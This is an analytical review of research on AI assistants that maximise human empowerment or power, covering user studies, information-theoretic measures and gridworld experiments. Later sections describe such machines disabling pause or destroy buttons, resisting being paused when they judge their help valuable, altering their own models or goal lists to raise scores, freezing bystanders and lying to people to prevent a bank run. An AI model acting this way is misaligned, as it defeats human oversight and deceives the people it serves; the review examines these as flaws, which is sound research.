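In the simulated tests, one language model played the programmer and another the assistant, on 554 problems. With Gemma 3 27B as the programmer and Llama 3.1 8B as the assistant, the pair solved 17.6% of the problems with Empower and at most 7.0% with any of the alternatives. The advantage was smaller in some other pairings. Llama 3.3 70B as the programmer and Qwen3 8B as the assistant solved 21.8% with Empower and 19.8% with the best alternative, with a standard error of 1.9 points on each figure. In that pairing, the programmer accepted more of the suggestions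 from an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens than from Empower, but solved slightly fewer problems.

### The study with 18 programmers

Each participant spent 25 minutes on a Python problem without help, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was Llama 3.1 8B trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which.

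When asked which assistant they would most enjoy using, 14 of the 18 people (78%) chose Empower. The reported p-value of 0.015 is the probability that at least 14 would choose it by chance if people had no real preference. Counting equally lopsided results in favour of the other assistant would double this to about 3%. Eleven of the 18 found Empower's suggestions more relevant, which could easily have happened by chance.

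Participants accepted 8.08% of Empower's suggestions and 6.18% of the other assistant's, which is the 31% increase reported in the abstract. They rejected more than nine in ten suggestions from both. Empower made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333, so each participant accepted about 17 from Empower and 21 from the other assistant on average. They later deleted an average of 9.6 characters per accepted suggestion with Empower and 12.9 with the other assistant. Empower's suggestions were about half as long, which alone might explain the difference in deletions.

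The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that people prefer an assistant that interrupts less and stops sooner. It gives weaker evidence that the link with empowerment explains this preference, because a simpler rule for making fewer, shorter suggestions might have pleased people as much. Ellis and colleagues also picked η = 4 after a pilot study in which participants tended to prefer it, so human feedback helped set the stopping point. The reported results cover preferences and editing, but not whether people solved the problem more often or faster.

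The study provides much less evidence about a powerful machine that maximises human empowerment. Its assistant could only propose text, and the person could reject each proposal. The assistant's training compared different lengths of a program that already existed, and did not involve searching for actions that would raise empowerment. The hovering copilot is an example of what such a search can find, and Cannell's machine would search over everything it could do in the world.

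The stopping rule could also work differently with a stronger model. A threshold of 0.32 bits lets the assistant keep writing as long as the model considers the whole stretch of text at least 80% likely. If a future model could predict a programmer's entire program with 85% confidence, the rule would let the assistant write all of it. The programmer would have almost no effective empowerment left to protect, even if they wanted to make the decisions themselves.

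### When people want fewer options

People often make choices that leave them with fewer options. Myers and colleagues write that a family with a new child has fewer choices of holiday, but that nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children for that reason. In the discussion of Cannell's post, Charlie Steiner argued that a machine maximising a person's power would oppose that person spending it on anything. Another commenter gave the examples of a tourist who boards a submarine and a protester who asks to be tied to a tree, and cited the hovering lander as experimental evidence.

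Cannell replied that most such cases exchange one kind of power for another. A submarine trip, for example, costs money but gives the tourist knowledge and a story that impresses friends. But someone can defend the theory against any counterexample by finding another option to count, which is the same weakness Marcus and Davis found in causal entropic forces. Cannell accepted that an expensive meal eaten alone at home is a real loss of empowerment.

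Cannell argued that the lander game is too short. If fuel were limited and the pilot had years to live after touchdown, a machine with a long horizon would land safely, because a crash would end all the pilot's options. That is probably right, but the machine would be landing to preserve those options, not because the pilot wanted to land. If the pilot wanted to visit a dangerous crater, the same reasoning would lead the machine to land somewhere safer.

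The hardest case is a person who wants to die. JenniferRM, another commenter, imagined someone who chooses death after 500 years of climbing mountains and proving theorems. A dead person has no empowerment, so the machine would try to prevent the death. Cannell agreed and argued that any well-designed machine should do the same. In Cannell's example, a cosmic ray gives a happy man called Bob a brain tumour that makes him suicidal. Before the tumour, Bob would have wanted to be helped if this happened to him, and even with the tumour he would probably prefer a cure to death.

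This is a good argument for treating Bob's tumour, but it is less convincing for JenniferRM's example, in which nothing suggests that the person is ill or suffering. Another commenter pointed out that several countries allow euthanasia. JenniferRM also saw that the problem isn't limited to death, because a machine that maximises someone's power has a reason to resist any reduction in it, however small. Cannell answered that the machine would give people power over itself, so nobody would have to negotiate with it. But a person could use that power to give up other options, so the machine has a reason to withhold power that could be used that way.

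A machine could change what a person wants instead of blocking a choice. Steiner worried that it would persuade or alter people until they wanted only power and never used it. Cannell thought that a superhuman machine would do better to create wealth itself than to turn people into better earners, and that it would have to preserve their identity for "their" empowerment to mean anything. Steiner replied that the machine would treat preserving identity as a constraint and still push for every change the constraint allowed. Cannell conceded that full optimisation might strip away some human values, and found it plausible that the machine would want people to move their minds into computers and have fewer biological descendants.

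### Mistakes, pleasures and difficulties

A person with more power can do more damage by accident. One commenter observed that people might reasonably want to be unable to destroy the sun with a typing error. A supporter of empowerment can answer that some restrictions increase empowerment in the long run. A gate at the top of the stairs takes one option away from a toddler but prevents a fall that could take away many more. The toddler doesn't know this, so the machine should calculate the toddler's empowerment using its own better understanding of the danger.

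That works for toddlers, but the same calculation would let the machine overrule adults. Suppose the rest of a climber's life is worth 1,000 bits by the machine's measure, and a climb carries a 1% risk of death. The expected loss is 10 bits, so the machine would oppose the climb unless the climb opened up at least 10 bits of new options. The climber's wish to see the view would not count. If the machine instead used the climber's own understanding of the risk, it would respect the climber's decision, but it might also help someone act on a mistake.

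For a machine that maximises a person's empowerment, pleasure and relief from pain count only so far as they affect what the person can do later. Cannell argued that curiosity, status and much of what people call fun serve empowerment anyway. A critic answered that people want these things for their own sake, and that animals and children play long before they could know play is useful. Cannell's solution is to have the machine learn people's short-term values and use empowerment for the long term, which is why the title includes "almost".

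This is more plausible than empowerment alone, but it brings back some of the work the proposal was supposed to avoid. The machine must now learn what people enjoy, and someone must decide how much enjoyment today is worth a given loss of options later. The critic also doubted that the long-term part leaves out only minor values. The omitted values determine what people eventually do with their power, including whether a distant civilisation is varied and interesting or consists of endless copies of one simple pleasure.

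A machine could also make life too easy. One otherwise enthusiastic commenter wrote that power won through effort is far sweeter than power received as a gift, and that people will always need something to strive for. Empowerment does not measure this difference. Learning to open a door and having a machine open it can add the same number of bits, although only someone who has learned can still open the door if the machine breaks down. A designer could therefore measure the person's empowerment with the assistant switched off, which would give the assistant a reason to teach people instead of doing everything for them. But the assistant would then also have a reason to withhold help from someone who did not want to learn.

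## Is influence over the future the same as the ability to get what one wants?

A person can have great influence over the future and still be unable to get anything they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant maximising a person's empowerment can prefer a situation where the person can attain none of their goals to one where they can attain all of them. The main alternative is to count the goals the person could attain. This avoids the problem only if someone supplies a suitable list of goals and an accurate model of how people behave.

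### Counting attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham treat a goal as a set of states, such as all the states in which the lamp is on. For each goal g on a list, they calculate the person's *goal-attainment capability* in state s:

C(s, g) = 1 if the goal already holds in s

C(s, g) = γ × E[C(s′, g)] otherwise

Here E is the average over the possible next states s′, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. C is zero if events end without the person attaining g. The capability is therefore the discounted probability that the person would attain g if they were trying to. The machine doesn't guess which goal the person has, but it needs a model of how they would act under each possible goal.

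*Individual power* combines the capabilities for all the goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

Someone who can attain any of k goals with certainty scores log₂ k bits on the measure. Its parameter ζ, which must be greater than 1, sets how strongly it favours reliability.

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from a set of conditions. It must count every listed goal equally and add nothing for a goal that nobody can reach. Delaying all goals by the same amount must not change which of two states gives more power, and the power a person has in two unrelated situations must add up. Power must also rise when probability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, which forces ζ above 1. The conditions on capability allow several formulas, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest.

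The light switch shows how individual power differs from empowerment. Suppose the only goals are "on" and "off" after one press, ζ is 2, and there is no discount:

| Wiring | Chance of getting "on" | Chance of getting "off" | Individual power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The switch works | 1 | 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The lamp obeys nine times in ten | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 bits | 0.53 bits |
| The lamp is dead | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
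| The lamp goes on or off at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 bit | 0 |

Empowerment gives the dead lamp and the random lamp the same score. Individual power ranks the random lamp lower, because a person with a dead lamp can be sure of getting darkness if they want it. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting ζ to 2 partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. With k goals, complete control then scores log₂ k and pure chance scores −log₂ k.

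The choice of ζ can reverse a ranking. The three-button lift, which stops at the right floor 23 times in 30, has an individual power of 1.20 bits if ζ is barely above 1, more than the 1 bit of the reliable two-button lift. If ζ is 2, the three-button lift scores only 0.82 bits. The conditions require some preference for reliability but do not specify how strong it must be.

### From attaining goals to having influence

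Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power to empowerment through a third quantity, *goal revelation*. This is the mutual information between a person's goal and the events that follow, or how many bits an observer of those events learns about the goal. If four goals are equally likely and each leads to a different room, watching where the person goes reveals two bits. Watching reveals nothing if the person would act the same way whatever their goal.

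They prove that

floor B ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised directed information ≤ empowerment

where B is a number calculated from individual power. Realised directed information is the flow of information from actions to events under the person's actual behaviour.

The last inequality holds because empowerment is the maximum over all the ways the person could behave, including the way they actually do.

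The middle inequality holds because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so events cannot carry more information about the goal than they carry about the actions. The difference between the two quantities is influence that the goal does not explain, such as the effect of trying things at random. The two are equal when the goal fully determines how the person responds to each situation.

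The first inequality comes from imagining an observer who guesses that the person's goal was whichever one the events satisfied. Suppose there are N equally likely goals, no course of events satisfies two of them, and none holds at the start. The observer is right whenever the person succeeds, which on average happens at least 2^I/N of the time, so the observer is wrong at most e = 1 − 2^I/N of the time.

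*Fano's inequality* turns this error rate into a limit on the observer's remaining uncertainty. Finding out whether the guess was right resolves at most H(e) bits, the entropy of an event with probability e. If the guess was wrong, the true goal is one of N − 1 others, which takes at most log₂(N − 1) more bits to identify. Subtracting both from the original log₂ N bits of uncertainty gives

B = log₂ N − H(e) − e log₂(N − 1)

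If e is higher than the error rate of random guessing, (N − 1)/N, the floor is zero.

For example, suppose a person could attain each of four goals nine times in ten. With ζ set to 1, which the theorem allows, their individual power is 1.85 bits and e is 0.1. Goal revelation and empowerment must then each be at least 2 − 0.47 − 0.16 = 1.37 bits.

The inequalities apply to the floor, not to individual power itself, which can be larger than empowerment. With ζ set to 1, the switch that works nine times in ten has an individual power of 0.85 bits, while its empowerment and its floor are both 0.53 bits.

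High individual power ensures that the other quantities, including empowerment, are high too, but high empowerment doesn't ensure that a person can attain anything.

### Seven useless toggles

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with an example in which a person stands in a hall with doors to four rooms and a board of seven toggles. The person wants to enter one of the rooms, and the toggles do nothing except change position. A robot can make either the doors or the toggles work, but not both, and the person has three steps in which to act.

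If the toggles work, at each step the person can flip one of the seven toggles or wait. That gives 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. If the doors work, the person can enter one of the four rooms at one of the three steps, or never enter any. That gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits.

| What works | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining each goal |
|---|---|---|---|
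| The toggles | 9 bits | 0 | 0 |
| The doors | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 1 |

A robot maximising the person's empowerment would therefore lock all four doors, even with only two toggles, which give 27 histories and 4.75 bits. It would also lock them if empowerment were measured only by the final state. In three steps the person can leave the seven toggles in 64 arrangements, which gives 6 bits, while the working doors lead to only five final positions, or 2.32 bits.

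Useless influence is common, which weakens the objection that the toggles are useless only because the example stipulates it, and that a robot ignorant of people's goals should not assume so. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. The number of things a person could change grows quickly with the time available, even if the number they care about stays the same.

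*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* reports a small test of an earlier version of its measure of individual power. The test used a gridworld where a locked door stood between a simulated person and their goal. Every open cell counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, a robot trained to maximise the measure learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that a robot can learn from the measure in a small world, but not that the measure works better than empowerment, because the researchers did not train a robot on empowerment for comparison.

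### A predictable interface that does the wrong thing

Goal revelation does not count the toggles, but it has a different flaw from empowerment. Suppose a person wants one of two outcomes, and a control panel delivers the chosen one nine times in ten and otherwise shows an error. Someone watching the result learns the person's goal nine times in ten, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

Suppose someone swaps the wires, so that asking for either outcome produces the other. An observer who knows about the swap can still work out what the person wanted, and goal revelation is still 0.9 bits. But the person now never gets what they want, so their individual power falls from 0.85 bits (with ζ set to 1) to minus infinity, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

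| Panel | Goal revelation | Chance of success | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wired correctly | 0.9 bits | 0.9 | 0.53 bits |
| Swapped | 0.9 bits | 0 | 0 |

The same thing happens with any number of goals, because mutual information depends on how well the events distinguish the goals, not on whether the events satisfy them.

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, met this problem when designing interfaces for people whose goals the computer does not know. They noted that shuffling the letters on a keyboard does not change how much information keypresses give about the text, since each key still produces one letter. To penalise the shuffled keyboard, they assumed that people give more erratic commands when an interface confuses them. Their score is the sum of the information the present state gives about the command and the information the command gives about the next state. The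 first term falls when commands become erratic.

In a study with 12 people, the computer rotated mouse movements by an unknown angle and adjusted the angle to maximise this score. Within half an hour, participants moved the cursor to its targets far better than with random rotations. For most of them, the computer settled on either no rotation or a complete reversal. Reddy and colleagues explain that people find a reversed mouse easy to understand and correct for.

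The proof about swapped panels assumes that the person keeps acting as before, but someone who noticed the swap could press the other button, just as people can use a reversed mouse. Individual power therefore depends on the machine's model of the person. A reversed mouse scores almost as well as a normal one if the model allows for learning, and very low if it does not.

Reddy and colleagues also had to decide how far ahead to measure influence. In data from an earlier Lunar Lander study, their influence score was higher for players who did worse. This was because a copilot that prevented crashes also ignored many of the players' commands, which lowered the score. The relationship reversed when the researchers measured how commands affected the end of the game instead of the next moment. Choosing the right time span requires some knowledge of what the user is trying to do.

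### How often the measures agree

The toggle board and the swapped panel are extreme cases, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 states each. In every state the person had eight actions, each leading to one of five outcomes with random probabilities. The five outcomes were also the five goals, and the person always chose the action most likely to produce the one they wanted.

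The inequalities held in all 50,000 states, as the proof requires. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of the environments, and goal revelation and the floor did so in 41.8%. (The floor ranks these states in the same order as individual power.)

This agreement is much better than the 2% expected by chance among 50 states, and the disagreements were often small. The state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation, and the state with the highest goal revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment. So in ordinary cases, a state that maximises one measure usually scores well on the next.

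But these worlds made agreement more likely. Every outcome was something the person might want, so there were no useless toggles, and the person always knew which action to choose. The measures also agreed less as the number of actions and outcomes grew, and the real world has far more of both.

Most of the observer's remaining uncertainty came from chance. Of the 2.32 bits needed to identify one of five goals, an average of 1.69 remained unknown because different behaviour could lead to the same outcome, and another 0.14 because two goals sometimes led to the same action. The second kind of loss can be much larger in other cases. If a hundred goals all lead to one of two behaviours, watching the person can reveal at most one bit about their goal.

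Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also propose a way to monitor a system already in use. It needs only two figures from the system's records, the share P of occasions on which people attained the goal they were pursuing, and the share Q of all the listed goals that a typical outcome satisfied. Goal revelation is then at least

P log₂(P/Q) + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(1 − Q)]

If people succeed 80% of the time and a typical outcome satisfies two goals out of ten, the result is 1.2 bits. A decline over several months could indicate that users are losing control. The success rate has to be tracked too, because the formula gives 0.32 bits even if people never get what they want. Someone also has to record what each person was trying to do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against training a system on this figure, because rewarding the system for its own measurement would corrupt the measurement.

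### Allowing for human mistakes

Empowerment assumes that a person can use every option perfectly, so a longer menu never scores worse. Individual power can take mistakes into account. Heitzig and Potham consider a machine that offers a menu of k options, each of which satisfies a different goal. The person is *Boltzmann-rational*, which here means that they are e^β times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other option. The best number of options is approximately

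k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With a rationality β of 2 and a reliability parameter ζ of 2, this gives 6.4, and six is the best whole number:

| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Individual power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |
| 50 | 13% | −0.22 bits | 5.64 bits |

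A menu of 50 options is worse than no choice at all by this measure, though empowerment rates it highest.

Designers should not take the number six as advice. It rises to 19 if β is 3, and falls to three if ζ is 3. Even with the best menu, the person picks the wrong option four times in ten, which few people would accept from a real machine. The model also ignores how a menu is organised. Someone can find a name among thousands in an alphabetical list, but would struggle if the order were random.

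A machine also has a reason to ask for confirmation, because people can make mistakes. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person wants the machine to do either A or B and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The machine decides in advance how many confirmations to require, and starts again if the person's answers disagree. Suppose each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. The person's capability for either goal is then highest with one confirmation, at 0.964, compared with 0.891 if the machine obeys at once and 0.958 if it asks for two.

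If each step of delay instead reduced the value of the outcome by 10%, the machine should obey at once. It should also stop asking for confirmation if the person's answers are no better than chance, because those answers carry no information.

That calculation assumes a machine that considers only the person's present power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* finds that a machine that gives more weight to the future asks more often. An irreversible action ends the person's choice, so each further question keeps both options open a little longer. This is a mild form of the hoarding seen in agents that maximise their own empowerment. The machine eventually obeys, because the person could not attain either goal if it never did.

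Individual power also rewards a machine for telling people what it will do. Heitzig and Potham prove that, when the person is perfectly rational, a machine does at least as well by publicly committing to its best plan as by keeping its plans open. For example, it could label its buttons and guarantee what each one does. This would help with the swapped panel, since a person who knows what the buttons do can choose the right one.

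### Who chooses the goals?

If individual power replaces empowerment, the problem of specification becomes how to specify the list of goals. Every goal on the list counts equally, so the result depends on how finely the list divides outcomes into goals. A panel that can produce a thousand shades of dim blue gives nearly 10 bits of individual power if each shade is a separate goal, but none if they are all one goal.

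Welfare economists have met a similar difficulty in measuring freedom of choice. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, show that the only way to rank sets of options that meets three plausible conditions is to count the options in each. They call this principle "naive". Other economists have responded by using people's preferences to help decide which options matter.

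Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list of goals can be badly chosen or manipulated, and they consider treating every possible state as a goal instead. But if every final arrangement of the person and the toggles were a goal, the toggles would again score higher than the doors, with 6 bits of individual power against 2.32, the same values as for empowerment measured from the final state. Individual power avoids rating the toggles above the doors only when someone has decided that the rooms matter and the toggles do not.

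The list can still be much less detailed than a full account of someone's values. It has to include what people might want, but it doesn't have to rank those things or say which of them a particular person wants now. Heitzig and Potham hope to draw the list from the general knowledge about human goals contained in large language models, without collecting data on individuals.

The model of human behaviour creates a similar risk. Heitzig and Potham warn that faults in training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, which would lead the machine into wishful thinking. In the menu example, if the machine modelled people as never making mistakes, its score for the menu of 50 options would rise from −0.22 to 5.64 bits, although the person would still pick the wrong option 87% of the time. A machine that can influence its own model, or the list of goals, could raise its score by changing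 either one, without helping anyone.

Errors in the model could also affect whether people can stop the machine. In one of Heitzig and Potham's calculations, a person has 100 bits of power with the machine's help and 90 without it, and a working pause button adds one more bit. The machine leaves the button working only if it expects the person to press it less than about one time in eleven. A model that exaggerated how often people press the button would give the machine a reason to disable it.

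Heitzig and Potham also suggest a compromise in which the machine gradually learns which goals a person is likely to have and gives those goals more weight. It could then ignore the toggles without anyone having to remove them from the list. But the machine would again depend on guessing what the person wants, and if it guessed wrong, it could close the door they need.

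## Whose empowerment should count when people's interests conflict?

An assistant that gives one person more options can take options away from someone else, even when it has no reason to harm them. This often happens in simulations. An assistant could instead maximise the combined power of everyone it affects, but its designer would then have to decide how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain.

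### An assistant, its user and a bystander

The experiments in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* used Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated five-by-five grid worlds. Each world has walls, boxes and three agents: an assistant, the *user* it serves and a *bystander* it doesn't serve. The user and the bystander each take the shortest path to a goal cell, earn a point on arrival and receive a new goal. Boxes can block their way, and only the assistant can move them.

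The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's effective empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. Neither kind was rewarded or penalised for what happened to the bystander. After training, the researchers estimated the bystander's effective empowerment at a horizon of three steps and summed it over the run. They counted a trained assistant as disempowering the bystander if this total was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

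They generated 100 random layouts for each of four sets of abilities. The share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander was:

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Walk around and push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Walk around and push or pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from outside the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

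Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite the result as 27% to 56%, which is the range for assistants that maximise empowerment. The range across both kinds of assistant is 27% to 96%.

This definition counts any fall, however small, so an assistant equally likely to help or hurt the bystander would score 50%. Five of the eight figures are within 11 points of that. The figures show that helping a user often hurts a bystander, but not that it usually does or that the harm is large. The program that generated the layouts put some boxes next to the user and tried to keep the rest off the bystander's path, so the user had more to gain than the bystander from moving boxes.

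### How the assistants caused harm

Among assistants that maximised empowerment, the more capable ones, which could move any box, did less harm than those that had to walk up to one. The researchers suggest that an assistant with more ways to help the user is less likely to choose one that hurts the bystander. The choice of objective made a large difference for assistants outside the grid, but no significant difference for those that walked around it.

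The researchers also looked at layouts where the harm was greatest. One assistant, which could only push boxes, moved them towards the bystander's goal and stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another, which could also pull, arranged boxes to form a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way.

Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so when the bystander tried to move near the user. This was a much bigger problem with goal inference, perhaps because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's progress. An assistant maximising empowerment had less reason to freeze anyone, since it already assumed that the bystander would move at random. The comparison may also make this assistant look better than it is, because a random assistant with the same powers would presumably freeze the bystander sometimes.

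In another layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would not help the user. As with impact measures, whether this counts as harm depends on the baseline. The bystander was worse off than with an assistant that acts at random, which sometimes moves the box by accident, but no worse off than with an assistant that does nothing.

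The paper also proves a general condition for harm. Suppose some of the assistant's actions raise the user's long-run empowerment and lower the bystander's by at least δ bits. If the trained assistant takes such actions η more times than the random one, the bystander loses at least ηδ bits through them, and is worse off overall if its gains from everything else are smaller than that loss. For example, ten extra actions that each remove 0.2 bits add up to a loss of 2 bits, which outweighs gains of 1.5 bits elsewhere. The condition does little to predict harm, because one has to know how the assistant behaves before applying it.

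### Adding the two scores together

The researchers then tried training the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They took the idea from *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020), where agents learned to work together by maximising shared empowerment alongside a task reward.

In 110 new layouts, an agent needed a key to enter its goal. An assistant that considered only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Using the joint score raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander earned significantly more reward, but the user earned significantly less. The assistant also has to know what each bystander can do, which is unrealistic in a crowd.

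A plain sum can also leave one person with no empowerment. An assistant maximising the sum would choose 5 bits for the user and none for the bystander (a total of 5) over 2 bits for each (a total of 4).

### Early experiments with groups

Empowerment can also rise because agents get in each other's way, so adding it up across agents is questionable. In *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2007) put two agents on an eight-by-eight grid whose edges wrapped around. Each agent sensed its own position and some or all of the other's. Sensing more of the other's position raised an agent's empowerment very slightly (by under 0.02 bits), but only if the two could collide. Collisions only stopped agents from moving, but this left information about each agent's actions in the pair's final positions.

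In a larger grid, agents moved at random and sensed how crowded their surroundings were. Empowerment was highest at a medium density. An agent with few neighbours had little to sense, and one in a dense crowd could hardly move.

Capdepuy and colleagues then let 1,000 agents move towards sensor readings that had previously gone with high empowerment. The agents formed dense clusters, rings like cell membranes and pulsing patterns, though none of these lasted. The researchers calculated empowerment from the pooled experience of all the agents, so the figure could rise while some individuals lost influence.

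### A formula for everyone's power

Heitzig and Potham designed a formula that gives more weight to people with little power. It starts from each person's individual power I, which is log₂ k for someone who can be certain of attaining any of k goals. The combined power of everyone at one moment is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over people

The parameter ξ, which must be above zero, sets how strongly the formula favours the least powerful. If ξ is 1, a person with k attainable goals contributes 1/k to the sum, and a smaller sum means a higher score. For two people, Ann and Ben:

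| Ann's attainable goals | Ben's attainable goals | Plain sum of individual power | Sum of 1/k | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 bits | 0.50 | 1.00 bits |
| 8 | 2 | 4 bits | 0.63 | 0.68 bits |
| 16 | 1 | 4 bits | 1.06 | −0.09 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 19.9 bits | 1.00 | just below 0 |

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from conditions that they think any fair measure should meet:

- It doesn't matter which person has which amount of power.
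- More power for one person, with no change for anyone else, is always an improvement.
- People whom a choice does not affect have no influence on how the measure ranks the options.
- Adding a person with unlimited power changes nothing.
- A delay that reduces everyone's chances in the same proportion does not change the ranking.
- Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one is an improvement, provided they do not swap places.

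These conditions require the exponential inside the sum. A further condition, that one person's power in two unrelated situations should add up, gives the logarithm. The last condition on the list could be replaced by the condition that some losses are so serious that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them, and the formula would be the same.

### Protecting a person's last bit of choice

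Suppose a group of people each have one bit of power, or two attainable goals. A machine could take one person's last bit, leaving them with a single possible outcome, and give k others as much power as it liked. Before the change, the sum is (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ). Afterwards, the person who lost out contributes 1 by themselves, and the others contribute a little more. The change therefore cannot raise the score if (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ) is at most 1, which means

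k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

With ξ at 1, this protects a person against gains to one other person but not to two, because the machine would make the trade if each of the two ended up with more than four attainable goals. With ξ at 2, it protects them against gains to three others.

In a world of eight billion people with one bit each, ξ would have to be about 33 to protect one person from being outweighed by gains to everyone else. But a small gain to someone with one bit less than everyone else would then count over eight billion times as much as the same gain to any other person, so the machine would impose very large losses on the rest of the world to help that person slightly.

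*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* recommends a ξ of at least 1 and suggests using 1. At that value, taking one option from someone who has 100 is acceptable if another person with 100 gains two, or if someone with 200 gains five. The formula gives a person's last few options a lot of weight, but gains to others can still outweigh them.

### Adding up over time and chance

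A machine also has to compare power now with power later, and certain prospects with uncertain ones. Heitzig and Potham define long-term power as

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣᵘ 2^(−ηP))^ρ]

The sum runs over future steps u, P is the combined power at each step, and E is the average over possible futures. The machine then chooses actions that lead to a higher L more often than the alternatives. Together with the formula for individual power, this gives a designer seven parameters to set:

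| Parameter | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|
| ζ | Reliable goals count for more than uncertain ones |
| γₕ | Goals that take people longer to attain count for more |
| ξ | The least powerful people count for more |
| η | Steady power scores better than power that rises and falls |
| γᵣ | Later power counts for more |
| ρ | Certain prospects score better than gambles |
| βᵣ | The machine chooses the highest-scoring action more consistently |

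Suppose a coin toss will leave one person with either 1 or 16 attainable goals. Their average power is 2 bits. With ξ, η and ρ all set to 1 and no later steps, the gamble scores only 0.91 bits, while having four attainable goals for certain scores 2 bits.

The conditions for time and chance are less restrictive than those for people. They allow plain averages and even formulas that favour gambles or unequal periods, but Heitzig and Potham chose the cautious versions because they want a machine to avoid both gambles and unequal periods.

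The order in which power is combined across people and over time also matters. Heitzig and Potham's formula combines people at each moment and then adds up the moments, so the score doesn't depend on who holds the power when. Suppose that in each of two periods, one person can attain four goals and another only one. The score is the same whether the two take turns or one of them dominates throughout. Heitzig and Potham also describe an alternative that first works out each person's power over their lifetime and then combines people. With ξ at 2, η and ρ at 1, and both periods counting equally, taking turns then scores −1.64 bits and permanent domination −2.09. They preferred to combine people first, mainly for practical reasons such as easier calculation.

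### What such a machine would do

Heitzig and Potham prove some predictions in very simple models with one person. For example, a machine does at least as well by publicly committing to its best plan as by not committing, if the person is perfectly rational and treats anything the machine has not ruled out as possible. The machine commits to what it would have done anyway, so the person loses nothing and may do better by knowing how the machine will react.

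Real plans would often be too complicated to explain. Heitzig and Potham suggest the machine could offer a few labelled buttons, each committing it to one plan. To choose the plans, it would sort the person's possible goals into groups, find the best plan for each group, move each goal to the group whose plan serves it best, and repeat. In the 2025 version of their work, the machine assumes that people expect the worst action it has not ruled out. They chose this assumption to encourage promises, and say it is not meant to be realistic. The proof does not cover a promise to one person that stops the machine from helping another.

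A second model gives the machine a pause button and a destroy button, and lets it disable either. A working button gives the person more power, because they might want to pause the machine, but a stopped machine cannot help them. The machine usually disables the destroy button, since destruction would end its help for good. It leaves the pause button working unless it estimates that the person will use it too often or that its help is too valuable to interrupt.

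The published thresholds for this model are unreliable, including the figure of about one press in eleven for a machine whose help is worth 10 bits. The calculation behind them uses a power of the number of bits where the formula for L has an exponential. With the exponential, ξ and η at 1, and later steps counting almost as much as the present, a machine whose help is worth d bits leaves the pause button working only if it expects to spend less than this share of its time paused:

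1/(2^d − 1)

The limit is one third if the machine's help is worth 2 bits, and about one in a thousand if it is worth 10 bits. The more useful the machine believes it is, the less willing it is to be paused. This is a serious weakness, because people most need an off-switch when a machine's beliefs are wrong. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the machine assume it may break down at any time, which would give it a reason to leave people able to manage without it. That should also reduce its resistance to being paused, although they have not tested this.

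Their other predictions are conjectures. They expect the machine to divide resources equally between two people if each person's power in bits grows in proportion to their share or more slowly. The formula supports this. If each unit of money buys one bit of power, splitting ten units equally gives P = 4 bits with ξ at 1, while giving all ten to one person gives about zero. But if two patients share ten tablets and a cure takes six, an equal split cures nobody, so the machine would favour one of them.

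They also expect the machine to follow social norms that help people attain their goals, and to be careful about giving anyone the means to harm themselves or others. It might gain more power than the people it helps, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand.

More worryingly, the machine might mislead people about one another. If savers withdraw their money only when they expect others to, a machine could prevent a bank run by falsely telling everyone that nobody else was worried. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for differences between what people believe about each other and what the machine believes about them. The gridworld test of their 2025 version had only one simulated person, so it provides no evidence about how the machine would treat people whose interests conflict.

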